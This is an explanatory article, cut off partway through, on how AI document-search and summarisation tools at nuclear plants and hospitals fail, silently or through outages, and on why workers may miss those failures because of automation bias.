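# Falling back to manual procedures when AI tools fail in safety-critical work

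## What the AI tools do and what a fallback is

In safety-critical work, a fallback is the planned way of doing a task when the usual tool is unavailable or its result is unfit to use. Hospitals keep paper forms for when the computers go down, and pilots learn to fly without the autopilot. Nuclear plants, hospitals and airlines now use AI tools to search and summarise documents and to advise staff. The usual response to worries about these tools is that people can go back to working as they did before. How well this works depends on what the tool was doing and how it failed.

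### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power plant. In November 2024, according to Utility Dive, PG&E announced that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a document tool made by the start-up Atomic Canyon, at the plant. The two companies described this as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

Reuters' *California's only nuclear plant to use AI* reports that the plant has about 9,000 procedures and 9 million documents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* puts the total at about 2 billion pages and says that navigating them takes long experience of the plant. Before the AI tool, workers (the people who use such a tool and act on its results) searched several on-site databases and sometimes pulled paper files, according to The Markup's *For the First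 Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (April 2025). PG&E estimated that this took about 15,000 hours a year. That older way of searching is the manual procedure, meaning the method that doesn't use the AI tool, even if it relies on ordinary software such as a keyword search.

Neutron Enterprise first retrieves passages relevant to a worker's question. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can then write a short summary of them. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation. For retrieval, Atomic Canyon trained a set of models called FERMI on roughly 53 million pages of public records from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These models turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the worker's question in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are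 closest, so a search can succeed even if the worker doesn't know the part number or the exact term. A mistake in retrieval carries over into the summary. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that feeding a language model the wrong content causes it to hallucinate, or state things that are false.

The first users could search only public regulatory records. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later, and Jordan Tyman, who oversees the project at Diablo Canyon, has since described a search tool that also covers the plant's documentation. The software runs on processors at the plant with no connection to the cloud, so sensitive documents stay on site. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, likened the tool to a "copilot" and said it is not a "decision-maker".

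Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup that speeding up document searches with AI isn't risky. If the tool fails to find what a worker is looking for, the worker can "just fall back to the previous way they would search". The article went on to deal with summaries. These might contain errors, but an error in a summary would not alter the documents that workers read. Put together, the argument runs like this:

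1. The tool finds and summarises documents. It makes no decisions and moves no equipment.
2. If it fails to find something, the worker can search the old way.
3. If it summarises something wrongly, the source document (the approved procedure, record or regulation that the summary describes) stays as it was.
4. So a failure of the tool leaves the worker no worse off than before the plant had it.

Unlike the remark about searching, the remark about summaries describes only the state of a file, not something a worker does. An unchanged procedure protects workers who open it, but not those who stop at the summary. The article assumed that workers read the documents.

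The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group that inspects the plant, first learned of the deal from media reports. After two fact-finding visits, it called the plant's use of AI "positive" and had no safety concerns at that time. Tamara Kneese of the non-profit Data & Society accepted that AI can make a narrow document search more efficient, but doubted that the plant would use it only for that.

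### From one plant to the US fleet

Since then the tools have spread widely. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) and offered it to the whole US fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) helped to develop and validate it. NIVA differs from Neutron, the Diablo Canyon tool, mainly in scope. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, Neutron connects to a single station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, while NIVA covers the shared knowledge of the industry. Its "knowledge assistant" answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and technical reports, and its "operating experience assistant" looks for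 earlier events at other plants that resemble the current one. Plants, including those of Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, tried both assistants for six months before the launch.

NIVA's answers include inline citations to the records behind them, so workers can check each answer. This strengthens the argument from 2025, because the source document is now easy to reach as well as unchanged. Published evidence on accuracy is much more limited. The trade journal NEI Magazine wrote that field testing at Diablo Canyon had proved the models could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it did not give error rates or describe the tests. EPRI's Robert Austin was more careful in his slides for an NRC symposium in March, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026). A note on the cover warns that every screenshot shows unverified output.

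By October, nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations this year, and most had accepted, according to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering society's magazine. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces long passages of the article. A second vendor, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners for its products, which help plants search their records and prepare regulatory paperwork. The magazine stressed that both companies' language models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Lauderdale does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term, according to a Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

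Two planned uses do not fit neatly within that boundary. One is a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA, which Austin describes as producing AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. NEI Magazine expects it to suggest likely points of failure and take plant staff through mechanical problems step by step, with citations so that engineers can check the advice before they touch any equipment. A human would still act, but on a diagnosis rather than a list of documents. Austin's slides scheduled the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot due "later this year". As of early December, neither Atomic Canyon nor its partners appear to have announced that the pilot has begun.

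The other is writing procedures. Tyman told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the next step at Diablo Canyon is to apply the search tool to work such as training, assessments and "developing procedures". The argument about summaries depends on the tool leaving the source document unchanged. If the tool drafts a procedure and the reviewers miss an error, that error becomes part of the approved text, and a worker who sets the tool aside and falls back on that text gets the same error.

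### What a worker does with the result

"AI tool" covers very different things, and it helps to sort them by what the worker does with the result.

The most limited use of these tools is finding documents. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes an AI agent at Southern Nuclear, which runs nuclear plants in the US South. The agent retrieves reports on past operating experience for maintenance crews preparing a job or troubleshooting equipment. If the crew then reads the reports, the tool has influenced only which ones they read.

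A worker who reads an AI summary may never see the original wording. Neutron Enterprise and NIVA both produce such summaries, and hospitals use language models to condense long patient records for doctors about to see a patient. A summary can leave out a condition attached to a step in a procedure, or an allergy noted once eight years ago.

When an AI tool gives advice, the worker receives a recommendation or a diagnosis and decides whether to act on it. In medicine, software flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan so that a specialist looks at it sooner. In aviation, Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reported an $875 million push by the Federal Aviation Administration to make US airspace more efficient. AI that helps to manage traffic counts as advice as long as human controllers give the instructions. In industry, Enlit's *New AI tool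 could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a trial of PRO-AID, a diagnostic system from Argonne National Laboratory, at a test facility for reactor components. The system diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem to the staff. The engineers took this as a sign that the system can be trusted in complex plants, but one faulty sensor is weak evidence for that.

Finally, a worker may let the tool control equipment. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA are preparing PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) calls a first-of-its-kind demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The tool acts before anyone reads its output, and the worker supervises.

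The consultancy ScottMadden argues that a document-search assistant should not need the same controls as software that influences equipment reliability or an engineering decision. That seems right when people read the documents the search finds, but it is less clear when they rely on a summary. If an engineer uses a summary of a maintenance history to judge whether a pump is fit for service, the document tool has influenced an engineering decision. One worker can use a product only to find documents while another relies on its summaries, so an operator can't decide which controls it needs just once, at the time of purchase.

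### Outages and silent failures

An AI tool can fail by giving a wrong result, which states something false or recommends the wrong action, or a missing result, which omits something the worker needed or is empty. The most important factor for a fallback is whether anyone can see the failure.

An outage is an obvious failure because the tool stops working. The screen is blank or the login fails, which nobody mistakes for an answer, so workers know they need the fallback. Outages can still be disruptive, particularly when many sites share one service. During its pilot, NIVA required an INPO login, and a fault in a shared login could shut out workers at many plants at once.

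A silent failure is a wrong or missing result that looks like a normal one, so nothing prompts the user to fall back to the manual procedure. Suppose an engineer asks for earlier failures of a certain type of valve, and the tool returns eight of the ten relevant reports in the records. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, is 80%, but the engineer cannot tell from the list that two reports are missing. Either of those two could describe the fault the engineer is investigating.

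Lauderdale's example, a tool that doesn't find what the worker wants, falls between these cases. A worker who knows that a certain report exists will notice that it hasn't come up and look in the old database. One who only wants to know whether such a report exists may take an empty page as the answer and conclude that the valve has never failed before. The software does the same thing both times, but only the first worker falls back. The second outcome is made more likely by what psychologists call automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated result, or the lack of one, instead of checking for oneself.

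### Three ways to fall back

The fallback Lauderdale had in mind is to return to the earlier manual method. This suits searching and reading, where a delay is usually tolerable and the old databases still exist, but it works only if somebody still knows how to use them.

Where a tool controls equipment from second to second, a human may be too slow to take over, so the fallback is often conventional automation, a simpler system without AI whose behaviour engineers can predict. Older technology already works like this. An automated insulin pump that loses the signal from its glucose sensor can return to a preset rate, and many airliners with electronic flight controls switch to simpler control rules when sensor readings conflict. The simpler system does less, so people have to do more, often when the situation is already difficult.

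The remaining option is to stop the work in a safe state, if there is one within reach. A maintenance crew can put down its tools until someone finds the right procedure, a hospital can postpone a routine operation, and air traffic managers can hold departures on the ground. A crew in the air can't stop in the same way, nor can a surgeon halfway through an operation. Maintaining a safe state can also take work, since a reactor that has shut down still produces heat that the plant must remove.

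All of these fallbacks depend on the same chain of events. Someone notices the failure, someone decides to switch, and the substitute for the tool (in most document work, the manual procedure) then succeeds in the time available. In the terms of a safety analysis:

P(fallback works) = P(failure noticed) × P(switch, given notice) × P(success in time, given the switch)

If noticing the failure, deciding to fall back, and doing the work manually each have a 0.9 chance of success (an invented value), the fallback works about 73% of the time. An operator may want safety credit for the fallback, meaning the reduction in risk that a safety analysis assigns to a protective measure. That credit depends on all three steps, not just the manual procedure. In an outage, the chance of noticing is close to one, so the result depends on the decision and the manual work. In a silent failure, that chance may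 be close to zero, and then even a perfect manual procedure adds almost nothing because nobody starts it.

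## How the tools return wrong or missing results

An AI tool can fail silently at any step between the original record and the answer on the screen. Suppose an engineer asks a document assistant how long a pump can run without its oil cooler, and the current procedure allows 30 minutes as long as the bearings stay below 80 °C. To give that answer, the software has to read the page, split it into passages, turn each passage into numbers, rank the passages by how well they match the question, and write a reply from the best ones.

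### From the page to the answer

Software can't search a scanned page until text recognition has turned the image into characters. Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon includes this step, according to Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024). On a faint scan, the software may read "30" as "80" or produce gibberish that no search will match. An engineer who opens the scan can spot the wrong number, but an unreadable page is harder to notice because it never appears in the results. De Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, describe a search system that Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian nuclear operator, built for its filings with the provincial energy regulator. They say that the accuracy of text recognition and table reading limits how good the searchable text can be.

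The records may also hold more than one version of the procedure. Suppose an earlier revision allowed 60 minutes. The two revisions share nearly all their wording, so they score about equally in a search by meaning, and the search can rank the old one first. An engineer who opens the source document will then find a genuine procedure that says 60 minutes, and can detect the error only by checking the revision number against the list of current documents. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports stale procedures as one kind of failure in a pilot at the same company.

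Next the software splits the text into passages, which in the Ontario system were 500 to 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a page. If the 30-minute limit falls at the end of one passage and the temperature condition at the start of the next, a search can return the limit alone. The engineer then sees a complete sentence with a number in it, and nothing in that sentence shows that a condition follows. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting also cuts cross-references.

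In the conversion to numbers, Atomic Canyon's FERMI models give a passage one weight for each term in a fixed vocabulary, and most of the weights are zero. The vocabulary treats a nuclear abbreviation such as "NRC" as a single term. According to Atomic Canyon's *fermi-1024*, the published description of one of these models, the match score between a question and a passage is a sum over all terms:

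score = Σ (term's weight in the question × term's weight in the passage)

A high score means that the passage and the question are about the same things, but the passage may not answer the question. For example, "the pump may run without its cooler" and "the pump must not run without its cooler" share almost every term but have opposite meanings. A nickname that only one plant uses for the pump may get no useful weight. The engineer doesn't see the scores or the passages that scored badly.

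Only the top-ranked passages go to the language model. If the right one ranks too low, the model "has no recourse", as de Costa and colleagues put it. Sending more passages helps up to a point, but it costs more and adds irrelevant text that makes the model more likely to miss the relevant facts. The Ontario team therefore changed the design so that the model can reword the search, try again and read a whole document when the early results suggest it is relevant. The model may then recover from a bad first search if something in the results shows that the search was bad.

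Finally, when the model writes the answer, it may drop the temperature condition even though the passage contained it, or invent a detail, such as a waiting time before restart. The engineer can catch an invented waiting time by searching for it in the cited procedure. But because the answer doesn't mention a dropped condition, the engineer has to read the procedure itself to learn that the condition exists.

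### Precision and recall

Alongside recall, researchers who test search tools measure precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. If the valve search from the previous section listed eight of the ten relevant reports and nothing else, the two measures come out differently:

precision = 8 / 8 = 100%

recall = 8 / 10 = 80%

The list looks perfect. An engineer can judge precision by reading the results, but recall depends on documents that are not there to read.

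A search tool that finds most relevant documents can still often return an incomplete list. If ten documents are relevant and the tool has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will find all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To find all ten 95% of the time, it would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each one. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a search that misses one oddly worded report will tend to miss others like it. Complete lists would then be more common than 60%, but incomplete lists would be missing more documents on average.

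People are bad at guessing how much a search has missed. The classic evidence is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), which studied lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit using STAIRS, an IBM program that searched for words and combinations of words. The database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many further searches as they liked, and work on each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

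To estimate recall, Blair and Maron took random samples from parts of the database where they expected to find more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own results. Across the 40 requests that the researchers measured, precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, although the lawyers believed they had found more than three-quarters of the relevant documents. True recall may be even lower, because the unsampled parts of the database could also contain relevant documents.

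The searches missed documents mostly because the records used different words from the lawyers' queries. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but people involved in it called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "we all know why we're here". One device had at least five names in the records, and tracing them took more than 40 hours of searching. The searches also missed documents with misspellings such as "guage". Having a lawyer run the searches instead of a paralegal made no statistically significant difference in a small test on five requests.

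Search by meaning addresses part of this problem, since it can assign similar numbers to "accident" and "unfortunate situation". Salton (1986), in a reply to the study, listed several remedies for keyword programs, such as adding synonyms and broader terms to a search. The 20% result comes from one program and one lawsuit, so it doesn't predict how well a modern tool will do. But users of AI tools could still make the lawyers' mistake of judging a search by the documents it returned, which were mostly good, because they too see only what the search returns. The study also applies to the fallback, because many workers would return to keyword search.

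### How much current tools retrieve

The published figures for FERMI come from its maker. Atomic Canyon (2024) announced that the model returned the correct result in the top ten about 98% of the time and in the top five about 93%, on a test the company built from real users' queries. This measure suits a search for one right document, such as the current procedure for a pump, but it doesn't show how many of ten relevant valve reports the model would find.

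The company also scored its models on FermiBench, its own nuclear test, using NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. Two FERMI models scored 0.74 and 0.72, compared with 0.64 for a general-purpose model of the same type. On a set of general search tests, all three scored almost the same. FERMI therefore seems to have an advantage on nuclear text, but neither publication gives its recall or an error rate for the summaries that a language model writes from its results.

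Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the nuclear industry still lacked standard tests for AI tools, and that Atomic Canyon would develop some with Idaho National Laboratory. Shared tests would be an improvement, though a vendor will have helped write them. According to NEI Magazine, the tasks will include finding documents, checking compliance and answering technical questions.

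In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Singh (2026) ran 800 questions over four sets of Indian government rules, using 54 combinations of text extraction, splitting and search method. The best combination, which used a small embedding model called BGE-small, placed 95.8% of the needed evidence in its top ten passages. The best keyword search reached 91.8%. Keyword search did better than the newer embedding method on two of the four sets of rules and worse on the other two.

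More than 98% of the evidence survived extraction and splitting in every setup, so most of the losses came from ranking. The test barely measured the effect of bad scans, because Singh discarded any question whose evidence did not match the extracted source text. Questions about tables and about what a rule does not allow were among the hardest for most methods. Keyword search placed only 56% of the evidence for the table questions and 45% for the rule questions in the top five results. Plant procedures contain many tables and many rules of this kind. The test also used only four documents, which are far easier to search than the nine million at Diablo Canyon.

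Results can be much worse on harder questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge each stage of a typical retrieval-augmented system on 200 questions from patients and licensing-style exams. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages it retrieved were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the facts a good answer needed.

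Poor retrieval can also do harm. The experts judged 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without the retrieved passages, but only 62% with them. When a needed fact was missing from the passages, the models were more likely to leave it out than when they answered with no passages. Kim and colleagues then improved the search and filtered out irrelevant passages. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose for all nine models they tested, although the two strongest did no better than they had without retrieval. A nuclear plant can't simply go without retrieval, because no general model has been trained on the plant's private maintenance history.

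In the nuclear field, Jeon and colleagues wrote 200 questions about two chapters of a safety report for a reactor design by the US company NuScale. GPT-4.1 wrote all the answers, but accuracy ranged from 43.5% to 81.5% depending on how it got its evidence. The most accurate method let the model decide what to read next based on what it had already collected, while the least accurate used the same documents and search functions without keeping track of what had been collected. An operator who knows only which language model a product uses therefore knows little about how often it will be right.

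Jeon and colleagues argue that the true failure rate of their best system is about 4.5%, because most of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in wording. That looks optimistic, because the category they set aside includes faulty reasoning as well as differences in wording. They also relied on other AI models to mark the answers, and sorted the errors using automatic scores for how well the evidence supported each answer. Even so, they counted clearly made-up information in only two of the 200 answers.

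At Ontario Power Generation, Mercier and colleagues compared their assistant with the existing manual search on 30 questions about engineering and inventory systems. On average, 72% of the assistant's top five results were relevant, against 56% for the manual search. Reviewers accepted the sources behind 80% of its answers, compared with 62% of the manual ones. With samples this small, the difference in accepted sources could be due to chance. The pilot measured precision but not recall, so it can't show whether the assistant missed fewer relevant documents than people did.

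### Omissions and inventions in summaries

A tool can retrieve the right source and still summarize it badly. The best measurements come from medicine, where clinicians can compare a summary with the patient's record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two such comparisons, one of them with GPT-4. A third comes from a live pilot, on a 24-bed hospital unit, of MedAgentBrief, a tool that Stanford researchers built to draft summaries of hospital stays (Stanford University, 2026). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports the doctors' feedback. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) made a similar comparison with technical material, using four models' answers to questions about cancer research papers.

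| Model or tool | Material | Omissions | Inventions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Emergency department visits | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries | Lin and colleagues |
| AI chart summaries | 147 summaries of patient charts | 46 | 5 | Lin and colleagues |
| MedAgentBrief | 100 summaries of hospital stays | 25% | 2% | Healthcare Purchasing News |
| GPT-5 | Research papers, 75 questions | 67 | 0 | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* |
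| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same 75 questions | 68 | 0 | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same 75 questions | 64 | 2 | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* |
| GPT-5 Nano | The same 75 questions | 66 | 7 | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* |

The tasks and counting rules differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. Still, GPT-4, the oldest model here, invented information almost as often as it left information out. In the newer results, inventions are rare but omissions are still common. In the research-paper test, the larger models invented nothing but omitted about as much as the smaller ones. Workers can check for inventions but not for omissions, and better models seem to have reduced inventions much more.

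Some omissions are a matter of opinion, because a summary has to leave things out. In the research-paper test, an omission was a point that the human expert made and the model did not, but GPT-5 also made 62 points that the papers supported and the experts had left out. Not all omissions are dangerous, either. The MedAgentBrief doctors rated 88 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm and 21 as having mild potential. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the study behind the GPT-4 figures, also reported that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

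Other results suggest that AI summaries omit important facts. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used software to pick out sentences in the records that a doctor would probably have included. The summaries had an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each, counting only those confirmed by at least one of two clinicians. The clinicians saw only the software's ten most likely candidates for each stay, so there may have been more omissions.

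In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) avoided the problem of incomplete records by inventing 1,268 patients, so they knew every finding in advance. The best of the ten models they tested missed roughly half of the clinically relevant findings when summarising a chart.

Doctors also leave things out of discharge summaries, though apparently less than AI tools do. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of AI and physician-written summaries without knowing which was which. They rated the AI summaries as less complete but about as correct. The two clinicians who reviewed each pair both trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones.

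Even a low error rate per sentence can make errors common in whole notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences in AI-generated clinical notes, which found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. If inventions occur independently, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). The evaluators considered 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

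Small models can be far worse. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models such as Mistral 7B on reports of operations to remove clots after a stroke, and found hallucination rates of 23–25%. The most common hallucination was the side of the body the vessel was on. Operators may want to use models of this size so that they can keep sensitive records on their own machines.

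A second AI model can check the summary, but it catches invented claims better than omissions. It can check each claim in the summary against the source, but to find omissions it has to read the whole record and decide what mattered. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this weakness "omission blindness". Lin and colleagues try to overcome it with software that learns from thousands of old summaries what doctors tend to include. The software takes less than 20 seconds per summary, but a plant would need a similar number of good human-written summaries to train its own version.

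### Outages and drift

Neutron Enterprise runs on site, so it may keep working when the plant loses its internet connection, though a fault in the local hardware could cause an outage. A document assistant needs several parts to work at the same time, including the login, the index, the ranking software and the language model. If five parts each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently (invented values), the tool is down for about 44 hours a year.

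Partial outages are more dangerous than complete ones because workers may not notice them. If the program that adds new documents stops, the search page still loads and answers questions using last month's records. Designers can make some of these failures visible by having the tool show the date of its last update or decline to answer when the evidence is weak. The Ontario assistant is designed to decline in such cases. It failed or declined to answer 7% of questions in the pilot, which is inconvenient, but workers then know to look elsewhere.

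Drift is a gradual loss of quality as the data or the questions change while the tool stays the same. For example, new equipment brings new names, and old revisions accumulate beside current ones. Growth in the number of records can also cause drift. Suppose a tool lists ten passages and the right one ranks sixth, below five less useful ones. If the records double and the new ones resemble the old, about ten passages will outrank it, and it will drop off the list. Blair and Maron described a similar decline in keyword search. As a database grows, users add search words to keep the list of results short, and each added word excludes some relevant documents. They calculated that a five-word search could find under 3% of the relevant documents, even on optimistic assumptions.

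An operator can't detect drift from a single answer and has to measure it. Mercier and colleagues load new documents into a test copy of their system, run a fixed set of questions and release the update only if the results hold up. They report that this prevented some of the losses from document updates. A fixed set can detect a sudden drop on familiar questions but not poor results on equipment the plant installed after the questions were written, so the set needs updating along with the records.

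## Why workers miss a tool's errors

Psychologists count two kinds of error as automation bias. In an error of commission, a worker follows a wrong result without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a tool gives the old limit of 60 minutes for a pump, and an engineer runs the pump for an hour without opening the current procedure. In an error of omission, a worker fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. This happens when the tool leaves two valve reports off its list and the engineer assumes the list is complete.

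The missing reports are harder to notice than a wrong limit, which may contradict what the engineer remembers about the pump. As with a condition dropped from a summary, nothing on the screen shows that they are missing. To find them, the engineer would have to search the records some other way, which is the work the plant bought the tool to avoid.

### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic comparison of people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed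 to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still handled more events correctly overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it.

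On average, students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then gave other students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant, in which a computer and the gauges disagreed and the reliability of each was stated. With both sources in plain view, students showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and trusting the aid over them. In the car scenario, students also leaned towards whichever source called for action, at least when acting was safe. The aid in the simulator typically recommended an action when the gauges called for none, so some of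 the commission errors there may reflect a preference for acting.

The students made more errors of commission than of omission, but omissions are probably more common in document work than they were in this experiment. In the simulator, a gauge that the aid did not flag stayed red on the screen for ten seconds. A report missing from a search result is harder to notice because it isn't on the screen at all.

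### Reliable tools and rare errors

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people monitor automation over longer periods. Forty people flew a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

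After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. The study shows that people catch fewer failures when the automation behaves the same way all the time and they have other work to do, which describes most uses of a document assistant. Because it compared steady with changing reliability, it doesn't by itself show that a better tool makes people less watchful.

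Research on rare targets is more relevant to very reliable tools, whose errors are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in simulated baggage scans. Cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Part of the reason may be that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly.

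Experts at work also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, half of them cancers, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity may not account for the whole difference. But one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they believed the cases were real patients, and they missed more cancers there.

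People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

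Evans and colleagues note that caution about rare events is usually sensible. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, makes this precise. Let p be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, and let the evidence ratio be how many times likelier the worker's observations are if the answer is wrong than if it is right. The worker should then check the answer when:

evidence ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless check / cost of a missed error)

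Suppose a missed error is as bad as a needless check. If half the tool's answers are wrong, a check is justified whenever what the worker sees is more likely with a wrong answer than with a right one, which means a likelihood ratio above 1. If only 1% are wrong, the ratio has to exceed 99, so the worker should let most doubts pass. But in safety-critical work, a missed error is far worse than a needless check. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold at a 1% error rate falls to about 0.1, and the worker should check even answers that look right. People's ordinary habits are much better suited to work where the two mistakes are equally bad.

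A more reliable tool also gives its user less practice at catching errors. An engineer who asks 50 questions a week sees about one wrong answer a week if the tool is wrong 2% of the time. At 0.1%, the engineer sees one roughly every 20 weeks, and only by noticing it. The share of answers that are wrong and get past the worker is:

uncaught errors = tool's error rate × (1 − share of errors the worker catches)

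Suppose the tool is wrong 2% of the time and the worker catches 80% of the errors (all values here are invented). Then 0.4% of answers are uncaught errors. If a better version is wrong only 1% of the time but the worker now catches just 30% of the errors, uncaught errors rise to 0.7%. A large enough improvement still reduces uncaught errors even if nobody checks, since a tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time can't produce more than 0.1% uncaught errors. But the operator should then attribute the safety to the tool rather than to the manual fallback, which hardly ever starts.

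The experiments are better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size or cause. Students with an aid watched less, and radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. The six radiologists did well as soon as cancers became common, so they had not lost the skill. Changed expectations explain their results better than lack of practice does. None of these experiments varied the error rate of a document assistant over months of real work, so nobody can tell from them how many errors an engineer would miss.

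### Doctors with wrong advice

More recent experiments test responses to AI advice, and in several the participants are professionals who would receive such advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

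Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six patients, so if only the three altered recommendations caused harm, the loss on those patients was about twice as large. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

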